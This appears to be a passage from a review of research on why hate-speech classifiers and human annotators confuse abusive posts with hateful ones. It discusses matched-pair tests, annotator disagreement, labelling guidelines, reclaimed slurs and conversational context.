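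One result points to the training labels rather than to wording. On sentences made from the same templates, the Davidson classifier was right 35% of the time when the group was women and about 70% of the time for each of the other groups. Yin and Zubiaga note that the annotators of its training data tended to label racism and homophobia as hate but sexism as offensive. If so, the classifier had learned the annotators' judgments quite accurately.

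Recent systems do far better on these tests. Paschalides and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck for GPT-6 Sol and 0.960 for Jev. HateCheck has been public for years, so some models may have been trained on its sentences. Good results show only that a model lacks certain known weaknesses.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck for a more direct version of the matched-pair test. They gave every version of 421 templates that exist for all seven groups to four large language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences) above 0.95 on the full suite. Yet changing only the group changed the verdict on between 0.9% (MiniMax) and 10.5% (Hy4) of the hateful templates.

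Most of these changes concerned women. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech, but the same sentence about "these women" as strong personal dislike. Its explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but the verdicts alone show that changing only the group named affected the outcome.

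The models also erred in the other direction. All four misclassified the same 26 sentences, where independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 3. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which the models labelled hateful. HateCheck has 192 such sentences, so each model got at least one in eight wrong. This is the same mistake as labelling the referee sentence hateful, but it probably has a different cause from BERT's, because models that handle negation and quotation well are unlikely to be just matching words. Wang and Song suggest that the models apply a broader concept of hate speech that includes severe abuse of anybody.

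### What grammar can and cannot add

The matched pair shares both vocabulary and grammar, which are different problems. Grammar should in principle help, because it shows who is attacking whom. In 1997, a program called Smokey used 47 features of grammar and meaning to sort messages into "flame", "okay" and "maybe". In 2016, Silva and colleagues searched social media for sentences made up of "I", an optional intensifier, a verb of hostility and a target, in that order. A pattern like this would pick out "referees" and "immigrants" as the targets in the matched pair, but it would then need a list of protected groups, or equivalent knowledge, to decide which sentence is hateful.

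*Leveraging Dependency Grammar for Fine-Grained Offensive Language Detection using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Goel and Sharma, 2022) describes SyLSTM, a neural network that uses grammar to classify tweets. The network first reads the tweet in both directions and gives each word a vector that reflects its context. A separate program then produces a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In the matched pair, the tree links "those" to the noun after it, and that noun to "stand" as its object. SyLSTM then mixes each word's vector with the vectors of the words linked to it, using weights it learned in training. It combines the result with its original reading of the tweet to compute a probability for each label.

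SyLSTM keeps the links in the tree but drops their direction and type, so it does not directly record whether a noun is the subject or the object of "hate". The tree also has no link between "they" and "immigrants", because working out what a pronoun refers to is a separate task. The two sentences in the matched pair have identical trees and differ only in the vector for one word and its effect on neighbouring words.

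On the Davidson tweets, SyLSTM scored a weighted F1 of 92.7, against 91.0 for a fine-tuned BERT, 90.3 for a network that did not use grammar, and 88.2 for a simpler classifier that counted words. SyLSTM has less than a tenth of BERT's parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). Like other overall scores on this collection, these show little about how well a model detects hateful tweets. The gain of 1.7 points over BERT could come from a rise of about 2 points in the F1 for abusive tweets or nearly 30 points in the F1 for hateful ones, and Goel and Sharma give no scores by category.

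It is also unclear how much of the gain came from grammar. The network without grammar also used different word vectors, and Goel and Sharma did not test SyLSTM with the parse removed. Replacing SyLSTM's randomly initialised word vectors with ones trained on Twitter text raised its score from 91.4 to 92.7, more than the 0.4-point gap between the random version and BERT. On another collection, where the task was to identify the target as an individual, a group or something else, SyLSTM scored 64.4 and BERT 60.9. That task is closer to what grammar should help with, though both scores are low. Adding the same grammar component to BERT did not work well, and Goel and Sharma suggest that BERT may already learn much of this structure.

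No study appears to have separated shared grammar from shared vocabulary as causes of the confusion between abusive and hateful posts. That would require comparing the hateful immigrant sentence with two sets of sentences. The first set would have the same grammar but different words, such as "We don't trust these plumbers, they're crooks", which shares only "they're" with the hateful sentence. The second would rearrange the hateful sentence's words into a different grammatical structure, such as "Those vermin can't stand immigrants", which insults people who dislike immigrants. All five words of that example are in the hateful sentence, and the cosine between the two is 0.85, almost the same as for the matched pair. If classifiers mostly labelled the first set correctly and the second set incorrectly, shared vocabulary would be the likelier cause.

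HateCheck does not fill this gap, because its non-hateful contrast sentences share words with hateful ones by design, as do those in its later version for other languages, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022). Two HateCheck results still suggest that words matter more than sentence patterns. Classifiers rarely misjudged sentences like "I really can't stand cauliflower", which has the same pattern as many hateful sentences. "We are a group of GROUP" is nothing like a typical hateful sentence, but the Davidson classifier flagged about 80% of such neutral statements.

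### Training on matched pairs

If classifiers fail because their training posts let them use shortcuts, training them on pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer should help. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tried this with HateCheck itself. They merged the abusive and harmless categories of the Davidson and Founta tweets into one non-hateful category, fine-tuned BERT on one of the two datasets, and then fine-tuned it again on part of HateCheck. To see whether the model had learned anything general, they repeated the experiment while holding out one of the 29 tests, one of the seven groups, or one of the 11 families of tests, such as negation or counter-speech.

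BERT improved greatly on new sentences from tests it had trained on, as expected, since many came from the same templates. It also improved on held-out tests and, even more, on held-out groups. For one tweet that said men were disgusting, which the annotators had labelled hateful, its predicted probability of hate rose from 21% to 98%, although men are not among HateCheck's seven groups. But BERT did not improve on held-out families of tests, so training on negation, for instance, did not seem to help with something as different as counter-speech.

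After extra training on HateCheck, BERT's macro-F1 on real tweets fell by a statistically significant amount. In the Davidson collection, about 82% of the non-hateful tweets are abusive, so a fall there probably means that BERT had become worse at telling hate from other abuse, which the extra training was supposed to teach. Some of the decline came from shortcuts that BERT learned during this training. For example, all of HateCheck's sentences with spaces between the letters are hateful, because they imitate attempts to evade filters. BERT became almost certain that a tweet asking for help with a scholarship, typed in this way, was hateful.

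This was a harsh test of the idea, because HateCheck has only a few thousand short, artificial sentences, and the researchers trained BERT on the tweets first and on HateCheck afterwards, so it could forget some of what it had learned from the tweets. Paschalides and colleagues used a much larger collection of posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. Some of the writers took an existing post and changed as little as possible to reverse its label, for example by replacing the group or negating a phrase. The researchers trained DistilBERT on about 28,000 of these posts and tested it on HateCheck, where it had a macro-F1 of 0.845. It scored 0.273 when trained on ordinary social media comments and 0.334 when trained on HateXplain, both below the 0.41 it would get by calling every HateCheck sentence hateful.

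That large difference fits the prediction, but the comparison isn't a clean test because the collection also differs from the other two in its definition of hate and in how its writers found their material. Only some of its posts are minimal edits, and nobody trained the same program without those edits. Like HateCheck, the collection consists of sentences that people made up to challenge classifiers. Training on one collection carried over well to another only in this case, so there is no sign of a similar gain on ordinary posts.

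The shortcut explanation also predicts that a program that passes the matched tests should no longer confuse abusive posts with hateful ones. GPT-6 Sol passes nearly all of these tests, yet it often mistook abusive posts in HateXplain for hateful ones. Logistic regression on word counts did slightly better on HateXplain (a macro-F1 of 0.64 against 0.60), although it can distinguish "Those vermin can't stand immigrants" from an attack on immigrants only by the phrases it has counted. Its one advantage over GPT-6 Sol was having trained on about 15,000 posts labelled in the same way as the test posts.

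## Explanation two: the categories overlap and annotators disagree

The word-count program outperformed GPT-6 Sol, which suggests that a classifier partly has to learn how a particular group of people used the labels. If those people could not reliably tell abusive posts from hateful ones, a classifier trained on their labels will also separate them poorly, and even a perfect classifier will appear to make mistakes when scored against those labels.

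### From seven labels to four

Founta and colleagues recorded this confusion in detail, because they tested their labels on small samples before paying to have 80,000 tweets labelled. In the first round, five CrowdFlower workers judged each of 300 tweets as "normal", "spam" or "inappropriate", and gave each inappropriate tweet one or more of the five labels for bad behaviour. The workers had read a definition of each label, but two of the definitions were nearly the same. "Offensive" meant profane, rude or vulgar language used to insult a person or group. "Abusive" meant rude or hurtful language with profanity that debases someone or shows intense emotion. Most tweets got a clear majority label, but 68% of the judgments were "normal" or "spam", so there was little data on the five labels for bad behaviour.

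For the second round, the researchers kept only the 88 tweets that workers had firmly agreed were inappropriate, and asked at least 10 people, usually about 20, to judge each one. This time workers agreed little about which label fit each tweet. To find out which labels they mixed up, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare the votes each label received across the tweets. The similarity was 0.74 for "offensive" and "abusive", 0.62 for "abusive" and "hateful", and 0.54 for "offensive" and "hateful".

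After dropping "cyberbullying", the researchers tried "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" in turn as the name for the merged label and got similar results each time. They then had the 300 tweets labelled again as abusive, hateful, normal or spam. At least four of the five judges now agreed on almost 70% of the tweets, though judges still occasionally confused abusive with hateful.

Agreement was lower in the full collection. At least four of five workers agreed on 55.9% of the 80,000 tweets, three agreed on 36.6%, and on the remaining 7.5% the winning label had only two votes. More than 80% of the judgments were "normal" or "spam", so some of this disagreement was probably about spam rather than hate. The choice of workers may also have contributed. Almost half were from Venezuela and fewer than a tenth from the United States. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language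 training data, a systematic review*, warn that workers from a mostly non-English-speaking country may have introduced biases when they labelled English tweets.

### The ceiling that noisy labels impose

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any classifier can score. Suppose every post has one correct label out of two under the written rule, and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. The majority of three annotators is right when all three are right (p³) or when exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)). If p is 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. A classifier that always applied the rule correctly would therefore match the majority label on only 78.4% of posts, and researchers would count the other 21.6% as its errors. If p is 0.9, it would match on 97.2%.

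Annotator errors lower the measured score much more when a category is rare. If 50 of 1,000 posts are truly hateful, the other 950 are abusive, and each annotator is right 90% of the time, the majority will on average label 48.6 of the hateful posts correctly but also label 26.6 of the abusive ones (2.8%) as hateful. About 75 posts then carry the hateful label, and about a third of those labels are wrong. A perfect classifier flags only the 50 truly hateful posts, so it has a measured precision of 0.97, recall of 0.65 and F1 of 0.78.

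| Each annotator is right | Perfect classifier's accuracy | Its F1 on hateful posts (5% of posts) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 0.27 |
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 0.46 |
| 90% of the time | 97.2% | 0.78 |

The top two rows are too pessimistic for the Davidson collection. Annotators who were right 80% of the time would have labelled about 10% of the non-hateful tweets as hateful, but only about 6% of all the tweets have that label. So if their errors were independent, annotators must have been right about non-hateful tweets at least 85% of the time.

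Adding annotators raises the ceiling on measured accuracy. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 is right 97.4% of the time. These figures hold only if the annotators' mistakes are independent. If most annotators regard sexist insults as merely rude, a larger group will make the same mistake more consistently. A classifier that learns this shared mistake can score above the ceiling, because it matches labels that are wrong under the written rule.

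### Posts with no correct label

The calculation assumes that every post has a correct label, which is doubtful for some posts. "Ruritanians always talk too loudly on trains" is clearly a negative remark about a national group, but whether it is bad enough to count as demeaning is a question of degree, and two careful readers who know all the facts could disagree. Radicalising posts leave even more room for disagreement, since annotators have to guess at the effect on readers. Vidgen and Derczynski argue that annotators construct agreement on abusive content among themselves rather than discover an existing true label.

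*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines annotator disagreement in HateXplain, where three people labelled each post. The three disagreed on almost half of the posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 68% of the posts whose final label was abusive, 51% of the hateful ones and 36% of the harmless ones. The high disagreement on abusive posts is consistent with classifiers' low scores on them. Abusive is the middle category, so annotators who disagree with that label may consider the post either harmless or hateful.

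The researchers emphasise that in 42.6% of the disputed test posts, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or abusive. In the other 57.4%, at least one annotator saw nothing wrong with the post, so annotators also often disagreed about the line between abusive and harmless.

They then trained BERT on the majority labels. It was right on 80% of the posts that annotators had agreed on and 58% of the disputed ones. Training it on the share of votes for each label did not help (58%), nor did averaging separate outputs for each of 106 annotators (55%). When the majority-label version was wrong on posts disputed between hateful and abusive, its average confidence score was 0.71, so a platform could not catch most of these mistakes by looking for low scores.

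The researchers conclude that the labels of disputed posts were never reliable. This is likely, but the 22-point gap doesn't show that these posts lack a correct label, because ordinary mistakes would produce a similar gap. If three annotators choose between two labels and are each right 80% of the time, they split on 48% of posts, close to the observed 48.7%. A perfect classifier would then match the majority label on 98% of unanimous posts and 80% of split posts.

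HateXplain provides better evidence, because its annotators marked the words that led them to their labels. When one annotator labelled a post hateful and another labelled it abusive, the words they marked still overlapped a good deal. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. These annotators were clearly reading the posts, but disagreed about whether the words were hateful or abusive. However, someone who had misunderstood the definition would also mark the right words and choose the wrong label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three votes per post can't separate real differences of opinion from noise.

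### Following a rule or giving an opinion

How much annotators disagree depends partly on what they are asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinion, so the labels work like survey responses. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a given rule, even if they disagree with it. Disagreement between descriptive labels may reflect real differences in what people believe, but disagreement between prescriptive labels means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. A platform that enforces a written policy needs prescriptive labels.

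In one experiment, researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson collection as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition.

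| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition was no better than no definition. The control group disagreed about much the same posts as the opinion group, which suggests that people given only a short definition fall back on their own views. As in the earlier calculation, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 72.5% agreement with the short definition therefore implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and the 93.7% agreement with the full guidelines implies about 97%. A majority of three would then be right about 93% of the time with the short definition and more than 99% of the time with the full guidelines.

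This was a small experiment on one collection, and high agreement doesn't guarantee good labels. Instructing annotators to call every slur hateful would also produce a high kappa. Still, the result weakens the idea that people cannot tell hate from other abuse. Most of the confusion went away once the annotators had proper instructions, and the tweets they labelled came from the same collection on which classifiers do badly.

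Detailed instructions for annotators seem to be rare, or at least rarely published. Of the 63 training collections that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 16 came with detailed guidelines, 20 with a brief summary and 27 with neither. One Portuguese collection records annotators' own opinions, while Davidson and colleagues gave their annotators a definition to apply. Researchers have used both kinds of labels for the same purpose.

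### Training on one collection and testing on another

Classifiers trained on one collection do worse on others, as expected if each collection reflects its own annotators and its own definition. This drop in performance is one of the best-established findings in the field. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review of this work, concludes that researchers had severely overestimated how well their classifiers would do on new posts.

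Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the categories of six English collections. They averaged the word vectors in each message, averaged the results over each category, and measured the distances between categories. Davidson's hateful tweets were close to the "identity hate" comments in a Wikipedia collection. They were farther from the hate speech in a collection by Waseem and Hovy, whose broad definition includes support for certain hashtags and criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument. A set of misogynous tweets was close to Davidson's abusive tweets, although other researchers define misogyny as a kind of hate speech. So a category labelled hate in one collection can resemble one labelled abuse in another. The method can't show how much of this comes from the annotators, because averaged word vectors also reflect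 topic and the search terms used to collect the posts.

In a larger study, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) examined 1,698 classifiers trained on nine collections. Classifiers trained on broad categories such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" did better on other collections than those trained on "hate speech". One would expect this if people largely agree on what is nasty but disagree about what counts as hate. Performance on a new collection also depended on, among other things, how well the classifier did on its own collection and how many words in the new one it had never seen.

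Pooling the collections does not remove the problem. Niaouri, Machado Carneiro and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning is heading to the SUD (Socially Unacceptable Discourse) analysis*, combined 13 of them into 470,768 texts with 12 categories. Their best classifier, ELECTRA (a relative of BERT), had a macro-F1 of 0.89 when separating unacceptable texts from the rest and 0.54 when choosing among the 12 categories. Rare categories account for some of the drop.

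With only the hateful, offensive and toxic texts, ELECTRA scored 0.85, but this does not prove that the categories are distinct. All the toxic texts came from Wikipedia discussion pages, while much of the offensive material came from Twitter, so the program could do well by recognising the source. In the same study, categories drawn from a single collection formed the clearest clusters, while the hateful texts, which came from ten collections, were mixed.

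Classifiers still had trouble in 2026 with collections they weren't trained on. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes artificial hate speech that researchers generated to train classifiers that generalise better. The best of these classifiers had an F1 above 70% on three of four outside collections, and one of them scored 89.8% on one collection but 70.9% on HateXplain. The collections differ in their labels as well as their posts, so some of the remaining errors may be disagreements between annotation projects.

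### Attempts at a common scheme

Researchers have proposed shared labelling schemes for years. In 2017 Waseem and colleagues proposed sorting abuse by whether it targets a person or a group, and whether it is explicit or implied. In 2020 Fortuna and colleagues recommended that researchers reuse existing categories, explain how any new one relates to them, and arrange labels in a hierarchy, so that hate speech can be a subcategory of a broader one. Few researchers seem to have adopted these proposals. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) finds that most still create their own labels from scratch, and that each set of labels is typically used for only one dataset.

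A different approach is to record more information than a single label can hold. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline each label rests on. Suppose one researcher counts attacks on nationality as hateful and another does not. If the annotators have noted the rule behind each label, the second researcher can relabel those posts without hiring anyone. *xList-Hate* (2026) likewise uses a checklist in place of one overall judgment. Muhumuza and colleagues would replace the line between abusive and hateful with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. They predict that annotators would disagree less on such a scale, but they haven't tested this. A platform that acts on the scores would still have to decide the score at which its rule applies.

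Meanwhile, researchers keep drawing the line in new places:

- *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) tells annotators that demeaning insults to individuals are typically hateful, which would cover "You're a clown and nobody at this club can stand you".
- *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines 16 collections and counts abusive posts as hate, and warns readers that this is a simplification.
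- *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which covers 14 languages, counts abusive posts as non-hate.
- *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) counts an abusive tweet in the Davidson collection as hate if at least one annotator called it hate, and leaves out the other abusive tweets. In HateXplain it leaves out every post with an abusive majority.

After the change to the Davidson labels, 69.8% of the "hate" tweets are ones that the original majority called abusive. These disputed tweets, which at least one annotator called hateful, outnumber those with a hateful majority by more than two to one. If the change covered the whole collection, the 1,430 tweets with a hateful majority imply about 3,300 disputed ones. That would be about 17% of the abusive tweets, and no annotator would have called the other 83% hateful.

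### Drawing the line by target

Founta and colleagues kept "hateful" as a separate label partly because of how its definition was worded and partly because votes for it did not correlate significantly with votes for any other label. In the second round, the correlation between "offensive" and "abusive" was 0.32, which was statistically significant, but the correlation between "abusive" and "hateful" was only 0.13, which was not. If the definition helped annotators tell the labels apart, they can separate hateful from abusive posts by asking whom a post attacks and why.

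The low correlation is compatible with the cosine similarity of 0.62 for the same pair. If one label gets 2, 4, 2 and 4 votes on four tweets and another gets 2, 2, 4 and 4, their cosine similarity is 0.9, because both labels get some votes on every tweet. Their correlation is 0, because tweets with more votes for one label do not tend to have more votes for the other.

Still, a low correlation is weak evidence that people can recognise hate, because votes cast at random would not correlate with anything either. With only 88 tweets, a true correlation of 0.2 could also easily have missed statistical significance. Agreement on which tweets were hateful would be better evidence, but Founta and colleagues report agreement only for all the labels together.

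More recent evidence partly supports drawing the line by target. Most of the collections in *When Does Hate Transfer?* define hate speech similarly, as an attack on people because of a protected characteristic, so researchers agree on the principle more than you would guess from their labels. The guidelines experiment shows that annotators can apply a detailed rule consistently to real tweets.

In ordinary annotation projects, though, the line remains blurred. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted tweets from several languages and countries into hateful, offensive and neutral, with a kappa of 0.50. When they separated violent from non-violent hate, the average kappa was 0.67. The two tasks differ in the number of labels and the type of kappa, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that annotators found it harder to decide whether a tweet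 was hateful than whether the hate was violent. Classifiers trained on the labels of Founta and colleagues also have difficulty with hate. In tests by Niaouri and colleagues, the best F1 on that collection was 0.89 for abusive tweets and 0.42 for hateful ones, though hateful tweets are also rarer.

A rule based on target easily settles cases like the insults to referees and immigrants. It helps less with a gendered slur aimed at one woman, because annotators must decide whether the writer is attacking her for being a woman or just using a common insult. Detailed guidelines can specify which label to use, and annotators will then agree, but another project may choose the opposite label.

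Röttger and colleagues compared annotators but did not train classifiers on the labels. A larger version of their experiment could measure how much of the classifiers' confusion between categories comes from vague instructions. Researchers would have annotators label the same few thousand posts with a short definition and with full guidelines, train the same classifier on each set of labels, and test both versions on posts that experts had labelled under the full guidelines.

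## Explanation three: the deciding facts are not in the post

Detailed guidelines help annotators apply a rule consistently, but they can't supply missing facts. Whether a post is hateful can depend on who wrote it, whom it addresses, what came before it in the thread and what the writer intended. A classifier that reads only the post has none of this information.

Consider the post "You people never change."

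| Who writes it, and where | Purpose | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger, under photos of a Ruritanian wedding | Attack | Hateful |
| The bride's Ruritanian cousin, under the same photos | Joke | Harmless |
| A football fan, to a referees' association after a bad decision | Attack | Abusive |
| A Ruritanian, in reply to "What did your landlord tell you?" | Quotation | Harmless |
| A neighbour, in reply to a call to expel all Ruritanians | Condemnation | Harmless |

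The words are identical in all five cases, so a program that reads only the post has to give them all the same label. If the five cases were equally common, the program would do best by always answering "harmless", which would be right 60% of the time. A better model, more training posts or more annotators would not raise that limit, although more annotators would reduce the effect of annotators' mistakes. Twenty people who saw only these words might all agree on "harmless" and still be wrong about the stranger.

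This argument is correct for posts like this one, but many posts are clearer. "Ruritanians are all thieves, keep them out of our town" is hateful in almost any thread, unless someone is quoting it. How much the argument explains therefore depends on how many posts need outside facts, and on whether a program could use those facts if it had them.

### Rules about intent, data without it

Platform rules often depend on the writer's purpose. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) quotes several rules that were in force in May 2024. X's rule on hateful entities covered those that had "systematically and intentionally" supported hateful conduct. Instagram might allow hate speech that a user shared to challenge it, if the user made that intention clear. TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does" attack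 people over a protected attribute, so a post could break that rule without hostile intent.

To check whether academic work records intent, the researchers then reviewed 42 papers, published between 2016 and 2024, that introduced datasets of online abuse. Of these, 20 mentioned intent in their instructions or definitions, 15 gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation or details about the user, and 14 asked annotators to identify the target. Only three did all of these things. Davidson and colleagues mentioned intent but gave no context, so their annotators had to judge what a writer meant from a single tweet.

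The review also covered 168 papers on detection algorithms from 2013 to early 2024. The researchers looked for ten kinds of information beyond the basic text. The most common was information about the user, which 16 papers used. Ten papers used information about the post, and two took account of a platform's rules. More than half of the papers (99) focused on comparing models' performance.

These counts show what researchers left out, but not how much it would have helped. One of the review's own examples is a misinterpretation of the text rather than really a case of missing facts. The classifier ToxicBERT flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat, but most people would recognise the exaggeration without knowing anything about the writer.

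### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs offer a better test, because the speaker's identity can change the label and a wrong decision can remove the speech of the people the rule protects. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. Six to nine members of the relevant community labelled each post, saying whether they would want a moderation program to report it as hate speech, once if the author belonged to the community and once if the author did not.

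For the slur against Black people, whether annotators would report a post depended heavily on who they imagined had written it. The researchers compared the share of annotators who would report each post with its score from Perspective, Google's older classifier. The average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined an author from the community and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective's score for each post was the same in both comparisons, so the share who would report it must have shifted by at least 28 percentage points on average. The gaps were 0.31 and 0.30 for the slur against gay people, and 0.18 and 0.22 for the slur against women, which are too close to show whether the answers shifted much.

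Annotators still disagreed when they knew the author's group. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for several annotators and missing answers. It did not exceed 0.33 on any question, and on whether to report a post by a community member it was between 0.17 and 0.20. One tweet joked that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

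Chance and colleagues conclude that disagreement is an essential part of how communities interpret reclaimed slurs. Their interviews with seven of the annotators support this, but the study's design probably lowered agreement too. They recruited the annotators through groups for AI researchers and gave them no training. Detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement in an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but nobody has tried the same with reclaimed slurs.

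In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used these 300 posts to test four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems built by companies or research institutes (Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective for comparison. They reduced the annotations to two labels, reclaimed and derogatory, by majority vote.

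The models' agreement with the majority label was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 for the three slurs combined. The models did best on the slur against women. On the slur against Black people, nearly every kappa was negative, and the highest was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with longer instructions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and was right on 37% of posts overall.

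The result is less damning than it looks, for three reasons:

- The annotators had answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the community, but the basic instructions to the models did not mention the author. The models lacked the very fact that the label depended on. The longer instructions supplied it, along with definitions, and this helped some models and hurt others.
- The majority labels are themselves shaky. When Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclaimed use that they had distinguished, alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the slur against gay people and −0.03 for the slur against Black people. A majority vote among people who agree no more often than chance is close to arbitrary, so no system could match it well. The models also did best on the slur that annotators agreed about most.
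- The models are old, and some had a different job. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, and WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

The audit is therefore good evidence that these systems should not decide such cases alone, but weaker evidence about whether a current model could decide them if given information about who was speaking.

### MultiPRIDE

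*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether information about a post's author helps programs identify reclaimed uses of words about LGBTQ+ people. Nineteen teams took part. The organisers searched for posts containing such words, including slurs and neutral terms such as "trans", and then favoured those with positive words such as "pride". Five native speakers labelled each post, and the majority decided. In the first part, programs received only the post. In the second, they also received the author's profile biography, which was available for Italian and Spanish.

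| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotators' alpha | Best macro-F1, post only | Best macro-F1, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.778 | 0.738 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.642 | not tested |

The scores rise with the annotators' agreement, but also with the number of reclaimed posts, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. A program that always answered "not reclaimed" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.48 in English, which makes the best English score look poor.

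The Italian score is high partly because some words were strong clues to whether a post was reclaimed. Of the 456 uses of "trans" that the organisers counted in the Italian test posts, 451 were not reclaimed. Some altered spellings of an Italian anti-gay slur occurred only in reclaimed posts. With these spellings, the deciding fact was in the post, because the community had marked its own use of the word. A program could therefore score well without recognising reclamation in general, and it would presumably stop working if hostile users adopted the spellings.

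Biographies helped little. Systems that competed in both parts did worse with biographies in 15 of 24 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.03. Ferrando and colleagues had expected an improvement, since whether a slur is reclaimed depends so much on who is writing. One of their examples suggests why biographies helped so little. In an Italian post that reclaims a slur, a woman describes herself as disabled and, using the slur, as gay, while her biography says only that circumstances are not favourable.

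Le Pollotec, Apostol and Truică (2026), in *NetGuardAI at MultiPRIDE*, fine-tuned a small multilingual version of BERT, and its F1 on reclaimed Spanish posts fell especially sharply, from 0.46 to 0.07, when they added biographies. They blame generic text such as "Music lover" and "Madrid". Their classifier also made mistakes on posts that a careful reader could have classed correctly from the text alone. It classed a self-mocking English post that began "I'm a degenerate" as hateful, and it sometimes classed reports of people shouting a slur in the street as reclaimed.

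### Studies that added the thread

Other researchers have given annotators and classifiers the earlier part of the conversation. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group of annotators saw only the comment, and another also saw the discussion title and the previous comment. Both groups judged whether the comment was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%) when annotators saw the context, of which 9 became toxic and 4 stopped being toxic.

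Labels changed more often among the toxic comments, which were rare. The annotators who saw the context labelled 16 comments toxic, and the other group had labelled 9 of those 16 harmless. A classifier trained on the labels made without context would have had the wrong label for more than half of the toxic comments. Some of the 13 changes probably reflect ordinary disagreement, though, because the two groups were different people and no third group repeated the task without context.

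The researchers then had annotators label 20,000 other comments, half with context and half without, and trained several classifiers. Adding the previous comment did not consistently improve AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. BERT's AUC was 0.76 without the previous comment and between 0.73 and 0.75 with it. Perspective's rose from 0.79 to 0.82, which was not statistically significant. But only 1.5% of the test comments were toxic, or about 30 in each test set, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain.

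*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), a later study by some of the same researchers, supports that reading. The researchers had 10,000 comments from news sites labelled again, this time with the previous comment visible. The majority label stayed the same for 94.7% of them. Giving Perspective the previous comment as well did not improve its overall performance. It clearly reduced the error on comments for which context had changed the share of annotators who saw toxicity by at least 20 percentage points, but such comments were too rare to affect the overall score.

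Other collections contain far more posts that can't be judged without context. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli had annotators relabel 8,018 tweets from the Founta collection, with and without the preceding tweets. The annotators labelled 18% of the tweets abusive or hateful without the thread, and 10% with it. One tweet, a sweary announcement that the writer is hanging up, looks aggressive alone but answers a friend's joke about making an angry phone call.

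Menini and colleagues also measured the correlation between the abusive label and the presence of a swear word. It was 0.77 when annotators saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the thread. This links the missing facts to the first explanation, because people who lack context fall back on vocabulary, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to associate swear words with abuse.

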